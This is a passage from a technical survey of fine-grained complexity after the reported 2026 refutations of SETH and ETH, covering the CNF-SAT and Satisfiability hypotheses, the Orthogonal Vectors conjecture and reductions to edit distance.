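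Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi proved a more general connection in 2006, which they called a duality between clause width and clause density. Let d_c be the best possible exponent, defined like s_k, for formulas with at most cn clauses of any width. As c and k grow, d_c and s_k approach the same limit. One inequality between the limits follows from shortening clauses, and the other from the sparsification lemma. SETH could therefore equally have been stated for formulas with linearly many clauses. The common limit is now known to be 0 instead of 1.

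### How many clauses a hard formula needs

A version of the CNF-SAT hypothesis restricted to linearly many clauses is thus false. To see how many clauses a surviving version needs, write m = D·n, where the density D may grow with n. There are two requirements on k:

1. To keep the number of branches at 2^(o(n)), k must grow faster than log D.
2. For Anthropic's bound to give time 2^(o(n)) on the resulting formulas, k must grow more slowly than (log n)^(1/4) / √(log log n).

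Some k satisfies both as long as log D also grows more slowly than this second expression. A density of D = 2^((log n)^0.2) is still small enough, and it eventually exceeds every fixed power of log n. So CNF-SAT with n·(log n)^100 clauses, for example, takes 2^(o(n)) time. This calculation relies on Majdoddin's statement of Anthropic's theorem, in which the hidden constant does not depend on k. Without that assumption, the argument still covers formulas with linearly many clauses.

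It fails when the number of clauses is n^a for some a > 1. Then log D is (a-1)·log n, and keeping the number of branches below 2^(εn) requires a width of about ((a-1)/ε)·log n. With a million variables, a trillion clauses and ε = 0.1, the required width is about 300. Because the width grows with n, no fixed k is enough. At widths of order log n, Anthropic's bound is worse than exhaustive search.

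Zhou gives a general test for whether an algorithm for fixed width k still saves a fixed fraction of the exponent when the width grows with n. Suppose the algorithm runs in time f(k)·2^((1-δ(k))n), up to a polynomial factor that doesn't depend on k. At width k(n), it keeps such a saving only if δ(k(n))·n − log₂ f(k(n)) is at least a positive constant times n. A large f(k) can therefore cancel the saving even if δ(k) stays at 0.5.

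The older k-SAT algorithms do somewhat better here because they save about n/k in the exponent at any width. Combined with clause shortening, they solve CNF-SAT in time 2^(n − n/O(log(m/n))). For n^2 clauses, the saving is about 1/log n of the exponent. This fraction tends to zero as n grows, so it doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

Refuting the CNF-SAT hypothesis for polynomially many clauses would require a fixed saving in the exponent at width C·log n for every constant C. No theorem suggests that it would be hard to extend Anthropic's bound to these widths from those it already allows. Zhou bases bounds for edit distance on self-referential SAT, whose formulas are in this range, with width slightly above log₂ n and slightly more than n^2 clauses.

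If the CNF-SAT hypothesis is true, it can replace SETH wherever a reduction accepts wide clauses. Williams's reduction to Orthogonal Vectors accepts them because n^a clauses give vectors of dimension n^a, which is only polynomial in the logarithm of the list length. The hypothesis doesn't help with bounds that used ETH, because those usually begin with a sparse 3-CNF formula and sparsification is not available for clauses of unbounded width. Rewriting n^2 wide clauses as 3-CNF takes at least about n^2 new variables, and a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT with that many variables would not contradict the CNF-SAT hypothesis.

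### A hypothesis from 1990

For bounds that used to rest on ETH, Brunner and colleagues recommend assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) instead. Stearns and Hunt stated SH as the conjecture that CNF-SAT has power index 1. A problem's power index is the smallest α (again, strictly an infimum) such that inputs of length L can be solved in about 2^(L^α) time.

After the refutation, several researchers independently suggested a similar hypothesis, known as Weak ETH. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1-ε)) for any ε > 0, where n is the number of variables. Pasin Manurangsi posted it under the name Almost-ETH on 27 October, one day after OpenAI's announcement. Brunner and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to SH. They prefer that older name, partly because other papers had already used "Weak ETH" for different hypotheses.

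One direction of the equivalence follows from the Tseitin encoding, which turns a CNF formula of length L into a 3-CNF formula with O(L) variables. An algorithm that contradicts Weak ETH therefore also contradicts SH.

In the other direction, suppose that satisfiability on inputs of length L can be solved in time 2^(L^(1-ε)). A 3-CNF formula on n variables can have length about n^3, and then L^(1-ε) may be much larger than n. Sparsification reduces the length, but in its usual form it produces 2^(ηn) formulas for a fixed η > 0, which is too many when the goal is 2^(n^0.99). The proof therefore lets η shrink as n grows. Setting η = n^(-δ) gives 2^(O(n^(1-δ))) formulas, each with O(n^(1+Cδ)) clauses, where C is a constant. A larger δ gives fewer formulas but more clauses in each, so δ has to balance the two. If C were 10 and ε were 0.1, one could choose δ = 0.01. This would give 2^(O(n^0.99))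 formulas with O(n^1.1) clauses each. Since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, solving each formula would take 2^(O(n^0.99)) time, and so would solving all of them, which contradicts Weak ETH.

A group at the University of California, San Diego had already shown that the same proof works for k-SAT at every fixed width k ≥ 3. SH is also equivalent to the corresponding hypothesis for every NP-complete satisfiability problem with a fixed, finite set of constraint types.

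SH and the CNF-SAT hypothesis may well be independent. SH allows satisfiability algorithms that take time 2^(n/2), so it doesn't imply the CNF-SAT hypothesis. The CNF-SAT hypothesis would imply SH if CNF-SAT were already hard with n^(1+δ) clauses for every δ > 0. Shortening the clauses gives formulas of length about n^(1+δ)·log n, and if SH failed by some ε > δ, one could solve each of them in time 2^(o(n)). But perhaps only formulas with n^2 clauses or more are hard, in which case this argument fails.

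The best support for SH is Majdoddin's theorem that algorithms with two balanced merges of a uniform type cannot save a power of n in the exponent, as refuting SH would require. Dias and Lima's lower bound of 2^(c√n) on the running time of the simplest form of OpenAI's method is much less reassuring. It is not known how far the true running time exceeds this bound, and if it were 2^(n^0.6), the method would refute SH.

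If the power index of CNF-SAT turns out to be below 1, Brunner and colleagues suggest conjecturing instead that it is at least some β between 0 and 1. If it is 0, one can still ask whether satisfiability takes more than quasipolynomial time, meaning time 2^((log L)^c) for a constant c.

### Carrying SH over to other problems

The main theorem of Brunner and colleagues turns a reduction from 3-SAT into a lower bound under SH. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction produces instances whose size N is at most about s^b, where s is the number of variables plus clauses in the formula. Then, under SH, no algorithm solves the target problem in time 2^(O(N^(1/b-ε))) for any ε > 0, even if the running time is multiplied by a polynomial in the input length.

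For a reduction with N = s^2, the theorem rules out, for example, an algorithm with running time 2^(N^0.45), because it would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^0.9). The theorem does not rule out time 2^(√N/log N), which would give about 2^(s/(2 log s)) for 3-SAT and is compatible with SH. If a hardness proof chains several reductions, their exponents b multiply. N can also be a parameter such as treewidth instead of the instance size, and the reduction itself may take time 2^(O(s^α)) for a fixed α < 1.

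Three examples from their much longer list show what changes:

| Problem | Size or parameter after the reduction | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH, for every ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Set on n vertices | n = O(s) | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(O(n^(1-ε))) |
| Travelling Salesman for n points in three-dimensional space | n = O(s^(3/2)) | 2^(o(n^(2/3))) | 2^(O(n^(2/3-ε))) |
| k × k Clique | k = O(s/log s) | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(O(k^(1-ε))) |

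For Independent Set, the old bound is false, and the bound in the last column is about the strongest one could still hope for. The bound for points in space loses only an arbitrarily small ε in the exponent. The loss is more noticeable for k × k Clique, where a 2^(O(k)) algorithm is consistent with SH.

This insensitivity to logarithms also helps, because reductions can now increase the size by logarithmic factors without weakening the resulting bound. For instance, Irit Dinur's version of the PCP theorem turns a 3-CNF formula into one that is either satisfiable or far from satisfiable, and increases the size only by a factor of a power of log s. Manurangsi observed that, under SH, distinguishing the two cases therefore takes more than 2^(m^(1-ε)) time for every ε > 0.

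Lower bounds for counting problems need only a weaker hypothesis, that counting the solutions of a CNF formula has power index 1. For example, this hypothesis implies that counting the solutions of a 2-CNF formula takes more than 2^((n+m)^(1-ε)) time, even though deciding whether a solution exists takes linear time. The proof uses a known reduction that turns a 3-CNF formula F into two 2-CNF formulas, each only a constant factor larger, whose solution counts differ by the number of solutions of F.

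### Why SH cannot give quadratic bounds

None of this helps with edit distance or Orthogonal Vectors. Suppose somebody solved Orthogonal Vectors in time N^1.01, times a polynomial in the dimension. Through Williams's reduction, where N = 2^(n/2), this would solve CNF-SAT in time

(2^(n/2))^1.01 = 2^(0.505n),

up to a polynomial in m. The CNF-SAT hypothesis would be badly wrong. SH would be unaffected, because 0.505n is larger than n^(1-ε) for every ε > 0 once n is large enough. Even a linear-time algorithm would only bring the exponent down to n/2.

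A better reduction can't fix this. Suppose a reduction could turn any N^1.01 algorithm for a quadratic-time problem into a satisfiability algorithm fast enough to refute SH, with total running time T = 2^(L^(1-ε)). In time T it can produce at most T instances, each of size at most T. The textbook N^2 algorithm solves each instance in at most about T^2 steps, and all of them in about T^3, which is 2^(3·L^(1-ε)). That also contradicts SH, for a slightly smaller ε, so the reduction would refute SH without any new algorithm for the quadratic problem.

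SH doesn't distinguish a running time from its cube, so it can't distinguish N^1.01 from N^2. Among the open hypotheses in this section, only the CNF-SAT hypothesis distinguishes 2^(0.95n) from 2^n, as SETH did.

### Keeping the logarithms

Some of the former ETH bounds depend on logarithmic factors that SH is too coarse to capture, so researchers have proposed finer hypotheses. While studying what the refutation means for learning theory, Xiaoyu Li suggested one for each constant c > 0, which states that no randomized algorithm solves CNF-SAT in time 2^(L/(log L)^c), where L is the total number of literals in the formula. According to Brunner and colleagues, the October algorithms refute the hypothesis for c < 1/2 and leave it open for c ≥ 1/2. At c = 1/2, whether the new bound 2^(O(L/√log L)) is strong enough to refute it depends on the constant hidden in the O.

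A larger c makes the hypothesis weaker, and so less likely to be false, but every hypothesis in the family still implies SH. Those with c between 1/2 and 1 would rule out a 2^(O(k)) algorithm for k × k Clique, because that algorithm would solve satisfiability in time 2^(O(L/log L)). The family can replace ETH only in bounds that were based on it. It does not give the lower bound for Orthogonal Vectors, because an N^1.01 algorithm for that problem would still take time exponential in n to solve satisfiability, and when L is proportional to n, that is slower than any running time Li's hypotheses rule out.

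Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis instead directly assumes the old bound for that problem, that no algorithm solves it in time 2^(o(k log k)). Exhaustive search tries k^k = 2^(k log₂ k) ways of choosing one vertex from each row. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that the new algorithms don't obviously do better, because translating the problem into a formula either takes too many variables or produces clauses whose width grows.

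The translation with few variables runs into the same difficulty as CNF-SAT. It uses log₂ k bits to record the choice in each row, so the formula has n = k·log₂ k variables. For every two vertices in different rows without an edge between them, it adds a clause that forbids choosing both. Each clause involves all the bits of both rows, so its width is 2·log₂ k. For k = 16, the formula has 64 variables and up to 30,720 clauses of width 8. In general there are fewer than n^4 clauses, and their width is of order log n. The k × k Clique Hypothesis therefore implies that satisfiability at such widths has no 2^(o(n)) algorithm, but it does not rule out one that takes 2^(0.9n).

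There is some progress on special cases. Molter reports that OpenAI's tensor-network theorem gives a 2^(o(k log k)) algorithm when only o(k√log k) of the roughly k^2/2 pairs of rows have any missing edge between them. In November, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir posted a faster algorithm for finding cliques of fixed size, but Brunner and colleagues note that it improves only the constant in front of k log k.

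Szeider's hypothesis restores several ETH bounds with their logarithms, including those for packing cycles into a graph and for connecting given pairs of vertices by disjoint paths. It also restores the bound for finding a clique of size q in a graph with N vertices, which ETH had shown to take more than F(q)·N^(o(q)) time for any computable function F. The reduction divides the k rows of the k × k problem into q groups and makes a new vertex for every way of choosing one vertex from each row of a group, which gives about k^(k/q) new vertices per group. It joins two new vertices if all their choices are compatible, so a clique of size q in the new graph corresponds to a solution of the k × k problem. If q grows slowly enough with k, an algorithm that finds q-cliques in time F(q)·N^(o(q)) solves the k × k problem in time k^(o(k)) = 2^(o(k log k)).

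### Assuming only that Clique is hard

One can also make a much weaker assumption about cliques, FPT ≠ W[1]. This is the standard hypothesis of parameterized complexity, which studies how running times depend on a second quantity besides the input size. It implies that no algorithm finds a clique of size k in a graph with N vertices in time F(k)·N^c, where F is computable and the constant c doesn't depend on k. An algorithm that runs in time N^(√k) would be compatible with this hypothesis. The k × k Clique Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], but no proof of the converse is known.

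Molter shows that many of the former ETH bounds follow from the modest assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. CNF-SAT is the simplest case. Describing k vertices of an N-vertex graph takes n = k·log₂ N variables, and as before, one wide clause excludes each pair of choices that is not an edge. With N = 1,024 and k = 10, the formula has 100 variables and clauses of width 20. Suppose an algorithm solved CNF-SAT in time 2^(o(n)), times a polynomial in m. For N large enough relative to k, the exponent would be at most n/k = log₂ N, so the exponential factor would be at most N. For smaller N, the factor would be bounded by a function of k. The algorithm would then find k-vertex cliques in time F(k)·N^c, contradicting FPT ≠ W[1].

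F is computable only if one can calculate how large N has to be. Molter therefore rules out only algorithms for which one can compute the input size at which a given saving begins. This is possible in principle for the October algorithms, so the restriction is mild.

Unless FPT = W[1], then, nobody will extend the October result to CNF-SAT with clauses of any width. This partly supports the CNF-SAT hypothesis, but not the part that matters most for Orthogonal Vectors. The formulas in the proof have about k^2·N^2/2 clauses, which is exponential in n for each fixed k, so the proof doesn't show that formulas with n^2 clauses are hard. It also doesn't rule out an algorithm that runs in time 2^(0.9n), since that would only find cliques in time N^(0.9k), up to a polynomial factor.

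The same technique gives bounds for graphs of small treewidth. Independent Set now takes 2^(o(n)) time on n vertices, but on a graph of treewidth t, Molter's assumption still rules out time 2^(o(t)) times a polynomial in n. Both can hold because t can be as small as a multiple of log n, and then a 2^(o(n)) algorithm is far too slow to help. Molter lists many such bounds from earlier reductions and proves seven more, six of which have the same function in the exponent as the old ETH bound. But FPT ≠ W[1] cannot replace SETH, because ruling out 2^(o(t)) does not rule out 1.9^t, so the exact bases that Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh derived from SETH need some other assumption.

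## Is the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture still standing?

The conjecture that no truly subquadratic algorithm solves Orthogonal Vectors (OV) is still open. SETH implied the conjecture but was not implied by it, so the refutation of SETH didn't decide it. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, November 2026) still calls it open, and *The Power of Bidegeneracy for Hypergraph Data Structures* (Bressan, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove new lower bounds. No refutation seems to have appeared by early December.

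*Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024) notes that most lower bounds attributed to SETH come from reductions from OV. SETH was only the reason to think OV is hard. These bounds are now as credible as the remaining evidence for the OV conjecture, which depends on how long the vectors are.

### The best known algorithm

OV is easy when the vectors are very short. There are only 2^d vectors of dimension d, so an algorithm can mark in a table which of them occur in the first list. It can then work out, one coordinate at a time, which of the 2^d vectors are orthogonal to something in that list. For a million vectors of dimension 20, this takes on the order of 20 million steps, while comparing all pairs takes a trillion. If d = c log₂ N, then 2^d = N^c, and the table method is truly subquadratic when c < 2.

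For larger c, the best known algorithm, published by Abboud, Williams and Yu in 2015, takes time N^(2-1/O(log c)). It cuts both lists into blocks of s vectors and uses a randomly chosen polynomial to test whether two blocks contain an orthogonal pair. Evaluating the polynomial on all pairs of blocks amounts to multiplying two thin matrices, which Coppersmith's 1982 method does in little more than one step per pair, so the total time is about (N/s)^2. But longer vectors give the polynomial more terms, and with too many terms the matrices are no longer thin, so s has to shrink as c grows.

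If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would be 1.75 for c = 16, 1.9 for c = 1,024 and 1.99 for c = 2^100. For a billion vectors of dimension 30,000, c is about 1,000, and the algorithm would be about eight times faster than comparing all pairs. If the dimension is N^0.1, then log c is about 0.1·log N, so the algorithm saves a constant factor however large N is.

OV has a truly subquadratic algorithm for each fixed c. The conjecture survives because the saving tends to zero as c grows. Until October 2026, the savings for k-SAT likewise tended to zero as k grew. Through Williams's reduction, in which c is 2m/n, the OV algorithm solves CNF-SAT in time 2^(n - n/O(log(m/n))), which has the same form as the bound from the older k-SAT algorithms. Satisfiability for formulas with linearly many clauses now takes 2^(o(n)) time, but there has been no comparable improvement for OV.

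### Two forms of the conjecture

The conjecture has two common forms, and they no longer have the same support:

- **Low-dimension form**: for every ε > 0 there is a c such that no algorithm solves OV in dimension c log N in time O(N^(2-ε)).
- **Moderate-dimension form**: no algorithm solves OV in time O(N^(2-ε)) times a polynomial in d, for any ε > 0.

*More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) states the moderate-dimension form as the claim that no algorithm is truly subquadratic in dimension N^δ, for any δ > 0. This is equivalent to the usual statement, which rules out algorithms running in time N^(2-ε) · poly(d) for any ε > 0. An algorithm for dimension N^δ also handles shorter vectors if they are padded with zeros. For longer vectors, N^2 is at most a polynomial in d, so checking every pair already takes time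 polynomial in d.

The low-dimension form implies the moderate-dimension form, because a polynomial in d is negligible when d is c log N. The converse may fail. For example, an algorithm with running time N^1.9 · 2^(√d) would refute the low-dimension form, because in dimension c log N the second factor is smaller than any fixed power of N. In dimension (log N)^3, however, the second factor is 2^((log N)^1.5), which eventually exceeds N^2, so the algorithm would be useless there. Such an algorithm would have refuted SETH before October, but it would not contradict any hypothesis about satisfiability that is still open.

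Abboud and colleagues note that the moderate-dimension form is enough for the vast majority of bounds derived from OV. A typical reduction lengthens its output by a factor polynomial in d, which hardly affects the bound when d is small. The main exceptions they mention are results on approximation, such as those for the largest inner product between two lists.

The new bounds by Bressan and colleagues seem to be another exception. They concern data structures that preprocess a hypergraph and then answer queries about it, such as whether some hyperedge avoids a given set of vertices. Such a data structure can solve OV if each vector of the first list becomes a hyperedge in a hypergraph with d vertices and each vector of the second list becomes a query. If preprocessing took truly subquadratic time and each query took time N^(1-ε), answering all N queries would solve OV faster than the conjecture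 allows. The theorem also rules out data structures slower than this by a factor of 2^(o(κ)), where κ is a measure of density that can be as large as d. That factor is negligible only if d is proportional to log N, so this part of the theorem depends on the low-dimension form of the conjecture.

### What satisfiability still supports

The low-dimension form of the conjecture followed from SETH through sparsification, which leaves at most Cn clauses and so gives vectors of dimension 2C log N. The October algorithms solve these sparse formulas in less time than it takes to write down the two lists, so OV instances built from them are no evidence that OV is hard. If Anthropic's bound holds in the form Majdoddin gives, the same is true of formulas with n·(log n)^100 clauses, so allowing slightly longer vectors doesn't restore the evidence.

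This doesn't make arbitrary OV instances easy, because the lists that come from formulas have unusually short descriptions. A 3-CNF formula with 40 variables and 400 clauses takes fewer than 8,000 bits to write down. The two lists made from it contain about a million vectors each, with 400 coordinates per vector, or more than 800 million bits in total. The October algorithms work on the formula. Two arbitrary lists of that size usually have no short description, and nobody knows how to use the algorithms on them.

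The CNF-SAT hypothesis supports the moderate-dimension form in full, because Williams's reduction works for clauses of any width. The lowest dimension in which it proves OV hard depends on how many clauses a hard formula needs. If formulas with n^2 clauses are hard, then OV is hard in dimension 4(log N)^2. Zhou derives hardness in dimension about (log N)^(2+ε) from the hypothesis about self-referential SAT, but notes that this does not by itself establish hardness in dimension O(log N).

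Getting from there to the low-dimension form would require a way to shorten the vectors of an OV instance, analogous to sparsification for k-CNF formulas. No such method seems to be known, so no open hypothesis about satisfiability is known to imply the low-dimension form.

### Cliques in hypergraphs

In 2018 the conjecture gained support that did not depend on SETH. Abboud and colleagues showed that a fast OV algorithm would give surprisingly fast algorithms for two problems on which people had made almost no progress.

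One of them is finding a clique of k vertices in a hypergraph whose hyperedges contain at most h vertices. Exhaustive search takes about n^k steps. If the moderate-dimension form is false, then there is an ε > 0 such that, for every h and every large enough k, an algorithm finds these cliques in time O(n^((1-ε)k)). The reduction works as follows:

1. Make k copies of the vertex set. The task is now to choose one vertex from each copy.
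2. Give every vertex a vector with one coordinate for each "forbidden" set, meaning a set of at most h vertices from different copies that is not a hyperedge. The vector of v has a 0 in that coordinate if the set contains a different vertex from v's copy, and a 1 otherwise. The k chosen vectors all have a 1 there exactly when the choice includes the whole forbidden set.
3. Divide the copies into two halves. For every choice of vertices in one half, multiply their vectors coordinate by coordinate. The chosen vertices form a clique exactly when the two resulting vectors, one from each half, are orthogonal.

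For h = 3 and k = 600, this gives about N = n^300 vectors on each side, with dimension about n^3 = N^0.01. An OV algorithm that takes time N^1.9 in this dimension would find the clique in time n^570 instead of n^600. The dimension grows with h, but a larger k keeps it small compared with N, so the same ε works for every h.

The theorem also covers cliques of minimum or zero total weight. To remove the weights, the reduction writes each one as a short string of digits, guesses the carries in the addition, and requires the squares of the errors in the digits to add up to zero. Expanding the squares produces products of two hyperedge weights. Two hyperedges can together contain up to 2h vertices, so the new hypergraph has hyperedges of up to that size. Its weights are small enough that an algorithm can guess the weight of every part of the solution and keep only the hyperedges that match.

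Alman and Vassilevska Williams have found faster algorithms for these clique problems on graphs, and Fischer has found them for hypergraphs. Fischer therefore lists the OV conjecture in moderate dimension among the results that have lost their basis.

The Hyperclique hypothesis treats each h separately, but the 2018 theorem makes a stronger claim, that a fast OV algorithm would give the same saving ε for all h. Fischer's saving depends on h. For h = 3 the proof gives a running time of O(n^3.99999) instead of n^4. The algorithm for each h uses the one for h-1 as a subroutine, so the saving presumably shrinks as h grows. Nobody has published an algorithm with a fixed saving for every h.

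Max-h-SAT is in the same position. Abboud and colleagues showed that if the moderate-dimension form is false, one ε > 0 is enough to solve Max-h-SAT in time 2^((1-ε)n), up to a polynomial factor, for every h. One can therefore still assume a version of SETH for Max-SAT: for every ε > 0 there is an h such that Max-h-SAT cannot be solved in that time. The algorithms published so far don't refute this, and it still implies the moderate-dimension form. (This follows from comparing the 2018 theorem with Fischer's, though apparently nobody has said so in print.)

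On its own, this assumption would be weak support. Before this autumn, nobody could beat exhaustive search for Max-h-SAT by a fixed fraction of the exponent even for h = 3, so a single saving that works for every h seemed remote. Now there is a saving for each h, and k-SAT was in the same position before its savings turned out not to shrink as k grows. Dense instances of Max-h-SAT are the only remaining obstacle to a single saving, since those with linearly many clauses are already easy.

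### Threshold circuits

The other problem from 2018 is to decide whether any input makes a circuit of threshold gates output 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1. Abboud and colleagues considered circuits with n inputs, at most cn wires and at most c log n layers, which they call sparse TC^1 circuits. If the OV conjecture is false, then there is an ε > 0 such that, for every c, the problem can be solved for these circuits in time O((2-ε)^n). At the time, no known algorithm improved on 2^n by more than a polynomial factor, even for circuits with four layers and 10n wires.

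The October algorithms solve this problem in time 2^(o(n)), whether or not OV has a faster algorithm. The proof takes two steps:

1. Replace every threshold gate by ordinary gates with at most two inputs. A lemma in the 2018 paper adds up f bits with at most 40f such gates, and another compares the sum with the threshold using a few more. A gate with 1,000 inputs becomes at most 40,022 small gates. In total there are at most 44 gates per wire, so a circuit with 10n wires becomes one with at most 440n gates.
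2. Apply the Tseitin encoding. By a lemma in *Faster #PPM from faster #3SAT* (2026), it needs at most four clauses per gate and one more for the whole circuit. Here that means at most 441n variables and 1,760n + 1 clauses.

The October algorithms solve a formula of this kind in time 2^(O(n/√log n)), regardless of the number of layers. This conclusion is inferred from the lemmas, not quoted from a theorem in any of these papers.

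Here the saving is the same for every c, so this evidence, unlike the evidence from hypergraphs, is gone completely. It also used to support the CNF-SAT hypothesis, because the 2018 proof goes from OV to CNF-SAT and from there to circuits. A fast algorithm for CNF-SAT would already have been enough to solve the circuit problem.

Abboud and colleagues also proved that any refutation of SETH would imply faster algorithms for threshold circuits with linearly many wires and a fixed number of layers, and suggested that sceptics start with that problem. The October algorithms solve it, although researchers found them by working on k-SAT itself.

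### More than two lists

In k-Orthogonal Vectors (k-OV) there are k lists of N vectors, and the task is to choose one vector from each list so that in every coordinate at least one of them has a 0. Exhaustive search tries N^k combinations. The k-OV conjecture says that for every k ≥ 2 and ε > 0 there is a c such that no algorithm takes time O(N^(k-ε)) in dimension c log N. Chukhin has proved it for constant-depth circuits in slightly higher dimension, but it is open for general algorithms for every k.

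The conjecture becomes a stronger assumption as k grows. Suppose an algorithm solves 2-OV in time N^1.9. For each of the N vectors in the third list of a 3-OV instance, we can delete from the other two lists the coordinates where that vector has a 0, then run the algorithm on those two lists. This solves 3-OV in time N · N^1.9 = N^2.9. So if 3-OV needs cubic time, 2-OV needs quadratic time, and the same argument works for every k. The converse is not known, so an N^2.9 algorithm for 3-OV could exist even if 2-OV needs quadratic time.

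For large k, a fast 2-OV algorithm would save much more time than this. As in the clique reduction, we can split the ten lists of a 10-OV instance into two groups of five and combine the vectors within each group. This gives a 2-OV instance with lists of N^5 vectors, which an algorithm with exponent 1.9 would solve in N^9.5 steps instead of N^10.

The support for k-OV is much the same as for two lists. Splitting the variables of a formula into k groups gives k lists of 2^(n/k) vectors. An O(N^(k-ε)) algorithm for k-OV would then solve the formula in time 2^((1-ε/k)n), up to a factor polynomial in the number of clauses if the algorithm's running time depends polynomially on d. The CNF-SAT hypothesis therefore implies the moderate-dimension form for every k. Deshpande and Mishra still derived the hardness of k-OV from SETH in November. Replacing SETH with the CNF-SAT hypothesis would repair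 the derivation, but the vectors would be longer.

Fischer's algorithm doesn't solve k-OV, even though the clique reduction uses k-OV as an intermediate problem. When the vectors come from a hypergraph, each coordinate stands for a set of at most h vertices, so it depends on at most h of the k chosen vectors. In general k-OV, a coordinate can depend on all k. Fischer reports a polynomially faster algorithm for a variant called (k,h)-OV when k > h.

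### How far to trust the conjecture

The two satisfiability assumptions support only the moderate-dimension form of the conjecture. The main other argument for it is that people have long looked for a faster algorithm without success. Bressan and colleagues trace a closely related problem, searching a database for entries that match a pattern with wildcards, back about fifty years. A truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance, the longest common subsequence or any of dozens of other problems would also refute the conjecture, and nobody has found one.

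These failures are not independent tests of the conjecture. Almost all the reductions are from OV to the other problem, so OV could be easy even if edit distance is hard. And since the reductions appeared, many researchers have probably taken the lower bounds as a reason to stop looking for faster algorithms.

The same argument from experience failed for several other problems this autumn. The 3SUM hypothesis dates from 1995 and ETH from 1999, and both had survived at least as much scrutiny as OV. They were refuted within weeks of each other, along with the hypotheses for shortest paths and hypercliques. OV is an obvious next target. Somebody has probably tried the same AI models on it already, but people rarely publish failed attempts, and two months is a short time.

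One result may partly explain why the new methods for 3SUM have not carried over to OV. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* studies problems that ask for one vector from each of several lists such that a fixed relation P holds in every coordinate. In the paper's terms, P has an OV gadget if a fixed number of coordinates governed by P can imitate one coordinate of OV, and the problem is then as hard as OV in low dimension. No gadget of any size exists if P is a Latin square, a table in which every symbol occurs exactly once in each row and column. The addition table of a group is a Latin square, so the 3SUM condition, applied coordinate by coordinate in a group, cannot imitate OV in this way. This excludes only one kind of reduction, and a different method could still refute the OV conjecture.

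Bressan and colleagues argue that a refutation would weaken their bounds only slightly, because an O(n^(2-α)) algorithm for OV lowers them by a factor of just n^α. With the first exponent below 2 for 3SUM, 1.9992, that is a reduction of less than 2% for a billion items. But α need not stay small once a conjecture has failed. Within weeks the exponent for 3SUM was down to 1.9945, and an n^1.5 algorithm for OV would reduce a lower bound of nearly n^2 to n^1.5.

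## What now supports the quadratic bound for edit distance?

Edit distance is the best-known problem whose lower bound comes from Orthogonal Vectors (OV), but the bound could still hold even if OV has a truly subquadratic algorithm, because it also follows from an older and safer assumption about circuits. The algorithms of October 2026 do not affect that assumption.

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. For example, "banana" and "ananas" are two edits apart, because deleting the b and adding an s turns the first into the second (Andoni and Shekel Nosatzki, 2020, *Edit Distance in Near Linear Time*). The textbook algorithm fills in a table whose entry D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other. If the last letters of these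 two prefixes agree, D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1). If they differ, D(i, j) is 1 plus the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1), which correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a substitution.

| | – | a | n | a | n | a | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| n | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
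| a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| n | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | **2** |

The standard dynamic-programming algorithm for edit distance fills in a table of about ℓ² cells for two strings of length ℓ. For two genomes of three billion letters each, that is 9 × 10^18 cells. The fastest known exact algorithms improve on this quadratic running time only by a power of log ℓ.

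The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two strings is the longest sequence of letters that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "banana" and "ananas" it is "anana". If only insertions and deletions are allowed, the edit distance is the total length of the strings minus twice the length of the LCS. In this example it is 6 + 6 − 2·5 = 2.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) also aligns two sequences from start to end, but one position may be matched several times in a row. The DTW distance is the smallest possible sum of the differences over all matched pairs. The strings "aab" and "abbb" have DTW distance 0, because repeating a letter adds nothing to the sum, although their edit distance is 2. Both LCS and DTW have quadratic table algorithms much like the one above.

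### From orthogonal vectors to strings

In 2015, the same year as Backurs and Indyk's theorem, two other papers extended the SETH-based bound to LCS and DTW. Bringmann and Künnemann showed that edit distance and LCS are hard even for binary strings. Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams needed five symbols for DTW, which Kuszmaul later reduced to three. The bound cannot extend to two symbols because DTW on binary strings takes only linear time, as Wang (2026) points out in *Fine-Grained Hardness of Approximating Dynamic Time Warping*.

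All these proofs turn two lists of N vectors of dimension d into two long strings. They start with coordinate gadgets, short strings that stand for single bits and are harder to align when both bits are 1. The published gadgets vary, but four two-letter strings are enough to show the idea for edit distance:

| | right bit 0: aa | right bit 1: ab |
|---|---|---|
| left bit 0: ac | 1 | 1 |
| left bit 1: ba | 1 | 2 |

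Each entry is the edit distance between the two strings, and it equals 1 plus the product of the two bits.

A vector gadget consists of the coordinate gadgets for all d bits in a row, with a long run of a fourth letter between neighbours. Because of these runs, aligning a coordinate with anything except its counterpart in the other string takes more edits than it saves. The distance between two vector gadgets is therefore d plus the inner product of the vectors. For example, the vectors (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) become ba…ac…ac and aa…ab…ab, which are three edits apart. If their inner product were 1, the distance would be 4.

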